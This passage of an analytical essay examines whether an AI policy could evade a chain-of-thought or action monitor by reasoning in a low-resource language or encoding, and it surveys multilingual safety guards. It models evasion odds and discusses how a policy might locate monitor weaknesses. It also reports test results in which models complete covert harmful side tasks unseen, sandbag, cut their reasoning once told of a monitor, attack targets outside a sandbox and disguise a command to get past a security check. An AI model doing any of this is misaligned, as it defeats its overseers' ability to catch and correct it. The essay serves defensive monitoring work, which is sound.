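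| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters and let the model finish | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On knowledge questions, answers depended more on the written reasoning in languages with fewer resources. This held for every change to the reasoning except the first, where the trend was not statistically significant. There was no such increase on reasoning questions. When the researchers replaced one word in the reasoning on knowledge questions, the probability of the answer fell noticeably in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba.

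The threshold for those percentages was a Δlog p of 0.01, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 was enough to count. The 35% for Yoruba therefore includes cases where the answer stayed the same. On questions about world religions, where the trend was steepest, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

The researchers' explanation, the Reliance Hypothesis, is that a model depends on its reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. If a model can recall a medical fact in English, it can ignore an error in its argument. In Yoruba, it may not be able to recall the fact, so it follows the flawed argument. A model has to work out a maths problem in any language, which would explain why the trend appears only on knowledge questions.

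The hypothesis fits the main pattern, but the evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Differences in the models' confidence could statistically account for most of the trend across languages. But confidence fell just as much on reasoning questions, where the models did not rely more on their written reasoning. Within a single language, answers did not depend more on the reasoning when the models were less confident. Resck and colleagues accept that they have not established the mechanism.

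Much of the Yoruba data was also unusable. The models produced both reasoning and an answer in the required form for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and two of the four models produced very few of the usable Yoruba responses. Without those two models, the trend on knowledge questions remained, but the contrast with reasoning questions was no longer statistically significant. Accuracy on the usable Yoruba answers was 31%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

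Zhao and colleagues found that models also relied more on their written reasoning outside English when solving maths problems. They made models reason in the language of the question, altered a number in the last sentence of the reasoning, and counted how often the models gave the altered number as their answer.

| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 56% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
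| R1-Qwen 14B | 26% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 12% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Llama 70B | 24% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

This seems to contradict Resck and colleagues, who found no trend on reasoning questions. However, the R1-Qwen 32B results do not follow the amount of training data either. The model copied the error about as often in Chinese as in Swahili, and less often only in English. The difference between English and Swahili also grew with model size. The 7-billion-parameter version copied errors about equally often in both languages, while the larger versions learned to disregard them only in English.

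The pattern does not hold for every model. R1-Llama 70B copied the error least in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B almost never copied it in any of these languages. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had memorized the answers during training. Copying a number from the last line is also weak evidence that the model used the rest of its reasoning.

### Why both results can hold

Onyame and colleagues report almost universal unfaithfulness, while Resck and colleagues report higher faithfulness in languages with less data. These findings are compatible because they concern different aspects of faithfulness. The hint test measures whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer, while altering the reasoning measures whether the answer depends on it.

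A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't disclose what shaped it. Suppose a hint favours answer C, and the model writes a plausible argument for C in Swahili, then bases its answer on that argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, so dependence is high, but the model fails the disclosure test because the text never mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found evidence that a hint can change a model's answer through the written reasoning even when the model does not mention the hint. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints far more often when allowed to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings, so some omissions may be due to short reasoning rather than concealment.

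Dependence helps a monitor when a harmful task is too hard for a model to complete without written reasoning, because some of the plan then has to appear in the text. Disclosure matters more when the plan looks harmless and only the motive is suspect, for example when an agent recommends a supplier because of an instruction hidden in an email. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports using written reasoning for monitoring but argues that it should not count as an explanation of a model's behaviour without separate verification.

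Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring reasoning may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have validated it least. The monitor would have to be able to read those languages, and they cite work in which AI evaluators scored text in lower-resource languages more generously. A similarly lenient monitor could pass harmful reasoning in Yoruba even if the reasoning were faithful. The monitored model would also have to reason in Yoruba, and when Zhao and colleagues simply asked models to do so, most wrote less than a fifth of their reasoning in it.

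## Whether a capable policy could exploit the gap

In most of the experiments so far, a user or a researcher chose the language or format. A policy that chose one itself, to get a harmful act past its monitor, would succeed only if five conditions held together:

1. The policy works better in the channel than the monitor reads it.
2. The policy can carry out the harmful act through that channel.
3. The policy can tell where the monitor is weak.
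4. The change of channel does not itself raise suspicion.
5. The policy is disposed to try.

Greater capability makes several of these five conditions more likely at once, so multiplying their probabilities as if the conditions were independent would understate the risk.

### Undetected success in one channel

A simple formula compares the channels open to a policy. In channel c, let p be the policy's chance of completing the harmful act and d the monitor's chance of catching it. If the two are independent:

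undetected success in channel c = p(1 − d)

The values below are invented.

| Channel | p | d | p(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Rare language | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Rare encoding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The policy is about six times as likely to succeed undetected in the rare language as in English. The monitor catches the smallest share of attempts in the rare encoding, but the policy's chance of success there would be only 0.1 even if the monitor caught nothing. To remove the advantage of the rare language, the monitor would have to catch about 94% of attempts in it (1 − 0.045/0.7). An operator therefore needs to know how well the policy works in each channel as well as the monitor's recall, because the channel with the lowest recall is not always the most dangerous.

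An ordinary test set can hide a monitor's weakness in a rare language. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of harmful cases in English and 60% in the rare language, and a developer tests it on 1,000 harmful cases, 990 in English and ten in the rare language. The expected detection rate is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 94.65%, which the developer would report as about 95%. If the monitor missed all ten cases in the rare language, the overall rate would still be about 94%. A policy that always chose the rare language would face the 60% detection rate instead of the reported 95%.

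Developers already measure something close to p(1 − d). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test on real Linux machines in which the model had to do an ordinary software task and an assigned harmful one without alerting a monitor. In the setting where it was stealthiest, the model completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and did so undetected in about 22% of them, so the monitor must have missed roughly 44% of the completed harmful tasks.

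That miss rate is far worse than the 5% in the invented English example. Anthropic searched for prompts that made the model as stealthy as possible, so the result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The experiment varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, but not the language. If a monitor already misses this much in its usual channel, a policy has less to gain from switching to another.

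### Whether the policy outperforms the monitor

A monitor smaller than the policy may handle some languages less well. On a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, Anthropic reports an average accuracy of 94.0% for Fable 5.1 and 89.0% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. An operator who used Sonnet 5 to monitor Fable 5.1 would have a monitor that makes nearly twice as many errors on this test as the policy it monitors.

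These averages could hide much larger gaps in individual languages. However, part of the difference would probably exist in English too. A monitor also has to recognise harm rather than answer exam questions, so agent guards are a closer comparison. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that some small guards missed more unsafe steps after translation, while frontier models hardly changed.

One counterargument is that the monitor and the policy often come from the same developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, monitored GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor Mythos 5.1. Such pairs have probably learned from much of the same text, so they should be good and bad at roughly the same languages.

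The monitor's task is also easier, because models usually read a rare language better than they reason in it, as one Qwen3 model did with Telugu. Similarly, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) reports that accuracy can fall sharply when models reason in encoded text. If the policy and the monitor have similar abilities, a rare language or encoding is therefore likely to hinder the policy more than the monitor, at least on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. The policy might still write a short message well enough, since that needs much less reasoning.

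A policy and a monitor that share pretraining may not perform equally well, especially if only the policy has tools. They may also both fail to recognise a kind of harm specific to one country.

A monitor from the same model family as the policy might also be too lenient towards it. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade examples of unacceptable behaviour and varied only whether it was told that they came from Claude or from another developer's model. It was more lenient towards Claude, but by only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, which would rarely change a verdict.

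The policy must also be able to keep to the chosen language or format. Models from 2025 often ignored requests to think in a particular language, but newer ones have much more control over their reasoning. OpenAI measured how often models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

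In an earlier post on the same ability, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. The newer figures make that less reassuring. But the system card's examples concern letter case, wording and subject, so they are only indirect evidence that a model could keep reasoning in Swahili. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, also found that the model's control over its reasoning weakens considerably as the reasoning gets longer.

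### What a change of channel can hide

Tool calls keep the same syntax whatever language the policy reasons in. If an agent plans a theft in Swahili, the bank transfer still has an account number and an amount in the usual fields. A monitor that reads only the reasoning might miss the plan, but one that also checks actions can compare the transfer with what the user asked for.

One of OpenAI's tests illustrates the difference, although it did not involve another language. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor would read its reasoning. The model then wrote much less reasoning, and a monitor that received only the reasoning caught fewer of the successful attacks. A monitor that also received the model's actions caught all of them. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts.

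A model's actions are less useful to a monitor when the harm lies in the content of a text. The tool call that sends a fraudulent letter in Yoruba looks like the one that sends any other email. Misleading summaries and bad advice raise the same difficulty. In such cases, the monitor has to understand the language well enough to judge the text.

Actions are also ambiguous when a policy sandbags, or deliberately does poor work, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. When OpenAI instructed its models to underperform, the first layer of its production monitor caught almost none of the sandbagging on multiple-choice questions and less than half on coding tasks. The models didn't need a rare language to escape detection, so a policy disposed to sandbag would gain little from using one.

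A low-resource language or unusual format would be most useful for a harmful task that requires long reasoning, because the policy would have to write that reasoning somewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra can hide such reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. When the model secretly worked on maths problems that required written reasoning, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and actions always detected this.

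Anthropic reported a related result in its April 2026 risk update on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not make the model worse at maths. If the exact wording had carried hidden information that the model needed, paraphrasing should have removed some of it and made the model's answers worse. The result covers only maths, and it provides little evidence about hidden information that a paraphrase or translation would preserve.

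However, models can now do more without any written reasoning. The UK institute estimated that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, could solve half of the competition maths problems that take about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. The estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in GPT-6 Astra's training data. If the trend is real, a policy will need to write a plan in any language for fewer harmful tasks. Rare languages would then matter less as a hiding place, but monitoring reasoning in English would also become less useful.

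### Finding where the monitor is weak

A policy could roughly guess a monitor's weaknesses from general knowledge, since its training data may include some of the many published results on the languages in which safeguards work badly. It could also use its own abilities as a guide to those of a related monitor. But the languages and formats it identified this way would often be ones in which it works badly too, so shared pretraining makes a monitor's weaknesses easier to identify but less useful to the policy.

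OpenAI found that reasoning about rewards, grading and oversight increased during capability-focused training in o3 and newer models. Apollo Research gives the example of a model that reasons it should follow the user's instructions because an action monitor might catch violations. But the model would need far more specific knowledge to predict whether that monitor will miss a particular email in Amharic.

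Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement in Mythos Preview by telling the model to attempt a harmful side task only when it was confident of succeeding undetected. On one benchmark, the model attempted just one task and succeeded about 35% of the time, well above its usual rate. On another, the same instruction made it attempt fewer tasks, but it succeeded in a smaller share of them.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not reliably recognise good opportunities for covert action. The evidence is limited because none of the tests closely matched the situations that most concern Anthropic, and neither benchmark required the model to choose between languages. Mythos 5.1 has since matched or exceeded earlier Claude models in most tests of covert tasks, so the conclusion may not hold for newer models.

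### Human attackers can try again

A person looking for a gap in a chatbot's safeguards can try a request in one language and, if it is refused, switch to another. If the operator closes their account, they may be able to open a new one. A deployed policy usually has fewer chances to experiment, because a single alarm could lead the developer to investigate every copy of the model.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the monitor catches failed attempts as often as successful ones.

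| Channel | One attempt | Tries until it succeeds or the monitor catches it | Ten attempts, despite being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5% | 4.5% | 37% |
| Rare language | 28% | 32% | 96% |
| Rare encoding | 8% | 29% | 57% |

The middle column represents a policy that loses its freedom to act once the monitor catches it. Its chance of succeeding undetected before then is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + d], or 0.28 / 0.88 = 32% in the rare language. The last column represents a person who can try again after each failure. The rare encoding is much more useful to a policy that can retry, because 72% of attempts in it fail undetected. Operators should therefore check whether the monitor detects failed attempts in a channel before dismissing that channel because the policy rarely succeeds in it.

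In tests with real attacks, retries helped attackers, but less than they would have if attempts were independent. In one benchmark that Anthropic used, attackers hid instructions in the material that an agent reads, and their chance of success against Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.4% with one attempt to 4.8% with 15. In a separate set of 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. Only 2.68% of all attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the scenarios. If attempts were independent, almost every scenario would have had a success, so some scenarios must be consistently harder to attack than others.

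These attackers also had advantages that a policy might lack. The automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic notes that real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection each time they try. OpenAI tests its models against attackers who adjust their strategy after each answer, and counts a defence as successful only if it holds in every attempt. Such tests come close to measuring the weakest point a persistent user could find, but they likely overstate what a policy could find in one careful attempt.

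In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic assumes that the model might be capable of every task in the main risk scenarios if nobody monitored it and it could learn from failures. The case for safety therefore depends largely on whether the model could do those tasks covertly and without practice.

The kind of monitor also affects how much a policy can learn. A monitor that reviews completed runs sends nothing back to the policy, while an agent guard that blocks an action gives it immediate feedback. The policy can then try the same action in a different form. Real-time blocking prevents more harm, but its feedback could help the policy find a language or format the monitor handles poorly.

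A policy has some advantages over a person because thousands of copies may be running at once. If each copy attempted a harmful act very rarely, tests before release could miss the behaviour. Current models seem bad at acting at such low rates. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the prompt included neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for producing it, the model never took the action in 4,000 samples, although about 40 instances would have been expected.

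### When a switch raises suspicion

A policy that suddenly starts to reason in Amharic during an English coding task would be easy to notice, even with a monitor that can't interpret Amharic. If a separate check detects the switch with probability f, independently of the main monitor, the probability of undetected success becomes p(1 − d)(1 − f). In the invented example, a check that detected 84% of switches would make the rare language no better for the policy than English (0.28 × 0.16 ≈ 0.045). Automatic language detection might reach that rate when the policy writes long passages in another language during English work, but it would be less reliable for a few words or for closely related languages.

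In one test that involved leaking confidential figures, an unusual format helped the monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was easier to catch than its predecessor because it usually used a conspicuous encoding.

Flagging unusual languages or formats is of little use when they are normal for the task. If a user writes in Yoruba, the operator wants a reply in Yoruba. An agent that translates documents or manages software in several countries may switch languages many times a day, and ordinary code contains strings that look encoded. Reasoning models also mix languages for harmless reasons, so flagging every switch would raise many false alarms.

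Odd-looking reasoning may also become a weaker warning sign as models' ordinary reasoning becomes less readable, because obscure phrases would then often appear in harmless reasoning too. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although most of its reasoning was still possible to follow.

This condition is therefore easiest to meet where a monitor is most likely to be weak for ordinary users too. An English-only coding service can treat Amharic as an anomaly, but a service for Ethiopian customers needs a monitor that can read it.

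### Whether a policy would try

A policy may be able to exploit a gap but never do so. To estimate how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves in ordinary work, OpenAI had the model continue 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for behaviour that users would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none as part of a broader misaligned plan.

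If the monitor were perfect, finding no such plan in 54,218 runs would suggest a true rate below about one in 18,000. If it caught only 60% of cases, the bound would be about one in 11,000. Neither figure is very informative about a policy that uses weak channels, because the monitor's recall there could be close to zero. In 9.6% of the runs, the model's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test, so it might behave differently elsewhere.

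OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that most of the evidence that models can evade monitors comes from tests that told them to. The decoy experiment is a partial exception. OpenAI had instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out the attack, but the model reduced its reasoning after learning about the monitor, even though it had not been told to hide. Mentioning the monitor had no similar effect when OpenAI told the model to sandbag on knowledge questions. Awareness of a monitor therefore seems to change the model's behaviour only in some situations.

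A policy might look for a way past a monitor just to finish a task that a safeguard had blocked, even if it had no secret long-term goal. The UK institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation that seemed to have internet access by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It may have attacked more readily because it often considered that the environment might be simulated.

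The closest case outside a test occurred during Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1. The model rewrote a routine command so that a malfunctioning security check would not recognise it, but another safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and attributes them to attempts to finish the user's task. It found no long-term strategy for evading oversight. The monitoring results in the OpenAI and Anthropic system cards include no case of a model switching to another human language to avoid a monitor.

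That absence would be stronger evidence if the monitors' recall were known for many languages. It still suggests that models do not commonly switch languages in response to monitoring in the settings the two companies examined, where an abrupt switch would probably attract attention.

Training could also lead a model to exploit the gap without deliberately searching for it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model receives fewer penalties for reasoning that the monitor cannot read. Over many training runs, this could favour languages or formats that the monitor handles poorly, even if the model never reasons about the monitor.

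Developers try to avoid this pressure, but they sometimes make mistakes. In 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes used to train Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the system that calculates rewards. The company does not know whether this had a significant effect. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Even so, the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not yet found the cause.

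## Ways to close the gap and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to convert everything to plain English before the monitor checks it. The developer then needs one good English monitor instead of one for every language and format. Speech recognition converts recordings, and a translation model converts text in low-resource languages. Errors in the conversion carry over into the monitor's results.

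### Translating before judging

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) describe a system that does this for 132 languages. A detector identifies the language of a text. English text goes straight to a 3-billion-parameter safety model, and everything else goes through a translation model first. To test the system, they translated 500 chatbot replies into the other languages.

| | English | Other languages |
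|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 96% | 65% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 1% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 70% |

If 100 of 10,000 English replies were harmful, a system with these rates would catch 96 of them and raise 99 false alarms. With the same mix of replies in the other languages, it would catch 65 and raise nearly 2,300 false alarms.

The same safety model produced both columns, so the loss comes almost entirely from translation. The translation model already supported about 50 languages, and Upadhayay and Behzadan trained it on the rest. Afterwards it scored 40 out of 100 on BLEU in the original languages and 19 in the new ones.

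Plentiful data did not guarantee a good result either. In French, X-Guard was right 70% of the time, compared with 87% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads French directly. In Hindi, X-Guard did better, with 85% against 73%. An operator should compare the two approaches in each language before deciding to translate. Upadhayay and Behzadan call their system a proof of concept and warn that it struggles with native slang, which their machine-translated test set probably contains little of.

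Better translation models make the approach more competitive. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, used toxic posts written and labelled by people in 17 languages. Translating into English and then classifying gave a higher AUC than the best available direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. But in the seven languages where a classifier had trained on posts from the same source, translation did better in only three. The researchers picked the best combination of models for each language, which favours translation because it offers more combinations. With one fixed direct classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

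Translation helped more in languages with more text and better translations, so it helps least in the languages where monitors most need it. Language models can also refuse to translate toxic text. Extra training on translation reduced these refusals but sometimes made toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages.

An operator could judge both the original and the translation and flag a text if either looks harmful. Suppose a guard that reads the original catches 60% of harmful texts and flags 4% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of X-Guard's. Together they would catch 1 − 0.40 × 0.35 = 86% of harmful texts but also flag about 26% of harmless ones.

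### Training on some languages for use in others

A guard that reads the original text avoids translation errors when judging it, but developers rarely have labelled examples in languages such as Hausa. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) try to train a guard without them. They translated a set of prompts into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual model. They averaged the model's internal representations for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster they chose one or two languages with more data, 13 in total, and trained the guard on translated examples in those. Hindi, for instance, represents Sindhi and Assamese, which the guard isn't trained on.

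The larger version of the guard, which has about 0.5 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 86.3 in English across six tests. In 11 low-resource languages absent from its safety training, the average ranges from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, a small loss for a model of that size.

The averages probably make the transfer look better than it is. Two of the six tests, HarmBench and RedTeam2k, contain only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the scores. CREST scored higher on both in Hausa than in English, which may just mean it flags more Hausa text. On the Aegis test, which includes harmless text, its F1 fell from 85.2 in English to 78.3 in Hausa. The 11 languages also include Thai, for which *Translate, then Detect* counts 36 million documents in a large web collection, compared with 280,000 for Amharic.

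Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both the training data and these tests. On a separate, untranslated collection of culturally specific harms, the larger version's F1 was 56.8, while PolyGuard's was 75.7.

The clusters seem to matter less than one might expect. On six Indic languages, a model trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 and one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, Chinese training was better by less than a point. In Sindhi, training on translated Sindhi gave an F1 of 85.6, compared with 86.1 for Hindi training. So a developer with a small budget may gain more from testing on original Sindhi examples than from training on translated ones.

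In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard on nine languages. Before translating the English examples, they had a language model adapt those tied to a particular country. For example, a question about a fake US Social Security card became one about a fake Indian identity card. After translating the examples, they translated each one back into English and discarded it if its safety label had changed.

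They also varied the number of training languages and tested each version in 17 languages. On the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, the average F1 was 70.7 with two training languages, 78.6 with four, and 79.0 with either nine or twelve. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number from two to four.

The 17-language average includes the guard's nine training languages, where its F1 averaged 79.3. If the same version produced both averages, its F1 in the other eight must have averaged about 78.7, almost as high. However, those eight are Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Swedish, which all have plenty of text. In UbuntuGuard's ten African languages, the guard's F1 was no higher than if it had flagged everything.

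### A small classifier built on local data

A government or company that serves one country can build a narrower guard. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) does this for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. An OpenAI model converts each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier uses them to judge the text. The classifier takes up 3.2 megabytes, and the team can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. The Singapore government uses the guard in its own AI services.

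LionGuard 2 was trained on only 26,207 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums. On RabakBench, it has an F1 of 88.1 in Singlish, while none of the other systems compared reached 70. Most of this performance comes from the local data. Across the team's tests, the average F1 was 80.3 with training on the local comments alone, 45.3 with public English datasets alone, and 81.5 with both.

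Tan and colleagues' classifier was weakest on Tamil, with an F1 of 66.6, while Google's commercial filter and Llama Guard 4 both scored about 73. When the researchers added machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples to the training data, the Tamil score fell to 23.1. They suspect the translations lost the comments' toxicity or got their meaning wrong.

This seems to contradict CREST, which was trained on translated examples and did well, but those examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, which lose less in translation than forum slang does. CREST's main tests were also translations, so they could not show much of what translation had removed. The Tamil test was built on local material, so its result is a better guide to how people actually write.

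LionGuard 2 also depends on an OpenAI embedding model that its developers do not control. If OpenAI changes that model, the team may have to retrain and retest the classifier. The choice of embedding model can greatly affect performance, and one alternative reduced the Tamil F1 to 3.8.

### Reading the model's activations

A monitor can avoid reading the text itself by using the activations of a model that has already processed it. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, look for the layer at which a model represents a sentence and its translation most alike. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction:

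U = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

The subtraction is necessary because some layers represent all sentences similarly. If translation pairs have an average similarity of 0.90 at one layer and unrelated pairs have 0.85, the layer scores only 0.05 because it hardly distinguishes one meaning from another. A layer with averages of 0.80 and 0.30 scores 0.50 and is far more useful.

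In Llama 3.3 70B, the score was highest at layer 57. Verma and colleagues trained a small classifier on that layer's activations, using harmful and harmless examples in about half of their 73 "languages" (53 natural languages and 20 text encodings). On four toxicity tests, the classifier averaged 73% accuracy with this layer, compared with 59% with the last layer.

For images and audio, OmniGuard repeats the procedure with two other models, pairing pictures with captions and recordings with transcripts. It is therefore a method for building separate classifiers. Its reported accuracy is 88.3% on images and 93.1% on audio. The table compares its accuracy on text with that of two other guards.

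| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard (strict version) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

OmniGuard loses less than three points between high- and low-resource languages, while PolyGuard loses 15. But OmniGuard's advantage may come partly from flagging more, since much of this evidence comes from tests that contain only harmful text. One guard in the comparison, which flags almost nothing, scored about 0% on five of the seven translated tests and about 50% on the other two, so those two must be roughly half harmless. On them, OmniGuard scored 76.7% and 75.1%, slightly below PolyGuard's 78.3% and 76.5%.

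The approach adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Verma and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds for a task that took the fastest other guard 4.85 seconds. It also reduces the mismatch between monitor and policy, since the classifier works from the policy's own representation of the text. If that representation doesn't capture the text's meaning, though, the classifier will probably fail too. The method requires access to the activations, which excludes customers of most commercial models but not their developers.

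Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found a more serious weakness in classifiers of this kind. They trained simple classifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's activations for English requests and applied them to nine other languages. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions in one condition and, in the other, requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process.

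| | AUC with ordinary harmless requests | AUC with harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing once it could no longer rely on superficial differences. Poor translation may explain part of that result, since the Amharic translations scored worst on an automatic check. The Telugu translations scored about as well as the Vietnamese ones, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese, so poor translation is a less likely explanation for the Telugu drop. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern.

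This also limits an easier remedy from Aziz and colleagues, who recovered much of the lost refusal rate by resetting the decision threshold with a few examples in each language. Where the AUC is as low as in Amharic, a new threshold would mainly block more harmless requests.

### Treating an unexpected language or format as a warning

AegisGuard did better on encoded text than OmniGuard, perhaps because it tends to flag what it cannot read. An operator can do this deliberately by adding a separate check that flags text the monitor cannot read. If the monitor catches 60% of harmful runs in some channel and the check flags 90% of the ones it misses, together they catch 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 96%.

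Harmless switches are much more common than harmful ones, so the check can raise many false alarms. Suppose an agent service handles 100,000 runs, of which 1,000 switch language for a good reason and another ten are harmful and use the weak channel. The monitor misses four of the ten, and the check catches 3.6 of those on average. If the check also flags all 1,000 harmless switches, reviewers face about 280 false alarms for each extra harmful run they find. If simple rules can account for 95% of the harmless switches, that number falls to about 14.

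Such rules would compare the language of the policy's output with the languages the task gives it reason to use, including the language of the user's messages, the language in the account settings and any language named in the operator's instructions. A translation request justifies output in the target language, but not planning the next bank transfer in that language. A web page in Amharic is a weaker justification, because an attacker may have written it. The policy may need to quote the page, but it has little reason to continue in Amharic.

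The rules should also depend on what the monitor can read. An operator whose monitor works in English has no reason to flag English reasoning about a Swahili request, even though it would count as a failure under Emmons and colleagues' legibility score.

A check for unprompted switches can help only when the model itself changes the language or format. If a user writes a harmful request in Amharic, there is no switch to detect, and flagging all Amharic text would put every Amharic-speaking user under suspicion.

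False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent guard wrongly blocks 1% of safe steps in English, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of 20-step tasks. If it wrongly blocks 5% in a low-resource language, it will interrupt 64%, and a person who writes in that language may find that the agent fails to finish most long tasks. In practice, errors cluster on certain requests, so some users would have no trouble while others could hardly use the service.

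An operator can send a flagged run to a stronger monitor or to a person who reads the language, instead of blocking it. The user then faces a delay rather than a refusal, but the delay could be long if, for example, the run is in Amharic and the operator employs no Amharic speaker.

Training can create the same unfairness by accident. If a guard sees Zulu mostly in examples of attacks, it may learn to treat Zulu itself as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to prevent this by including each of its 46 languages in both harmful and harmless examples. For each harmful subcategory, it also adds harmless requests on the same topic with similar vocabulary. Its smaller model has an average false positive rate of 4.3% on seven English benchmarks, but this does not establish whether the method protects Zulu speakers.

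### Matching the monitor to the policy

An operator can also look for channels in which the policy works well and the monitor does not, then either strengthen the monitor or stop the policy from using those channels. An English coding service loses almost nothing by forbidding its agent to write in Amharic, but a translation service can't do that, so it needs a better monitor.

A developer can reserve a strong monitor for the runs that a small one doesn't cover. Suppose the strong monitor costs 20 times as much per run, and 5% of runs fall outside the small monitor's coverage. Sending only those runs to the strong monitor roughly doubles the average cost (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95), while using it for every run would multiply the cost by 20. The saving depends on a language detector that works on short and mixed-language texts, and it shrinks if many customers write in languages that the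 small monitor doesn't cover.

Checking some languages is expensive with any monitor. Balani and Panda found that Qwen2.5 needs about eight tokens of Telugu for each word of the English original, but only about one token of Mandarin. Operators usually pay by the token, so the same message could cost several times as much to check in Telugu.

English tests are useful for choosing an agent guard. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger ranked guards by balanced accuracy, the order for Swahili and Amharic requests was close to the order for English, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. An operator could therefore shortlist guards in English and test only the best few in other languages.

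Adjusting the threshold is a poor substitute for a better guard. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tried a stricter rule under which a guard blocks a step only if it gives the highest risk score. Under this rule, translation changed the verdicts of the already sensitive guards more often, with a placebo-adjusted flip rate of 5.7 points for Nemotron 3.5 30B. The frontier models stayed within 0.2 points under either rule.

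### Reporting the worst channel

An operator needs results for each channel to decide where a better monitor is worth the money. The coverage table below uses invented numbers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Channel | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Policy's score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
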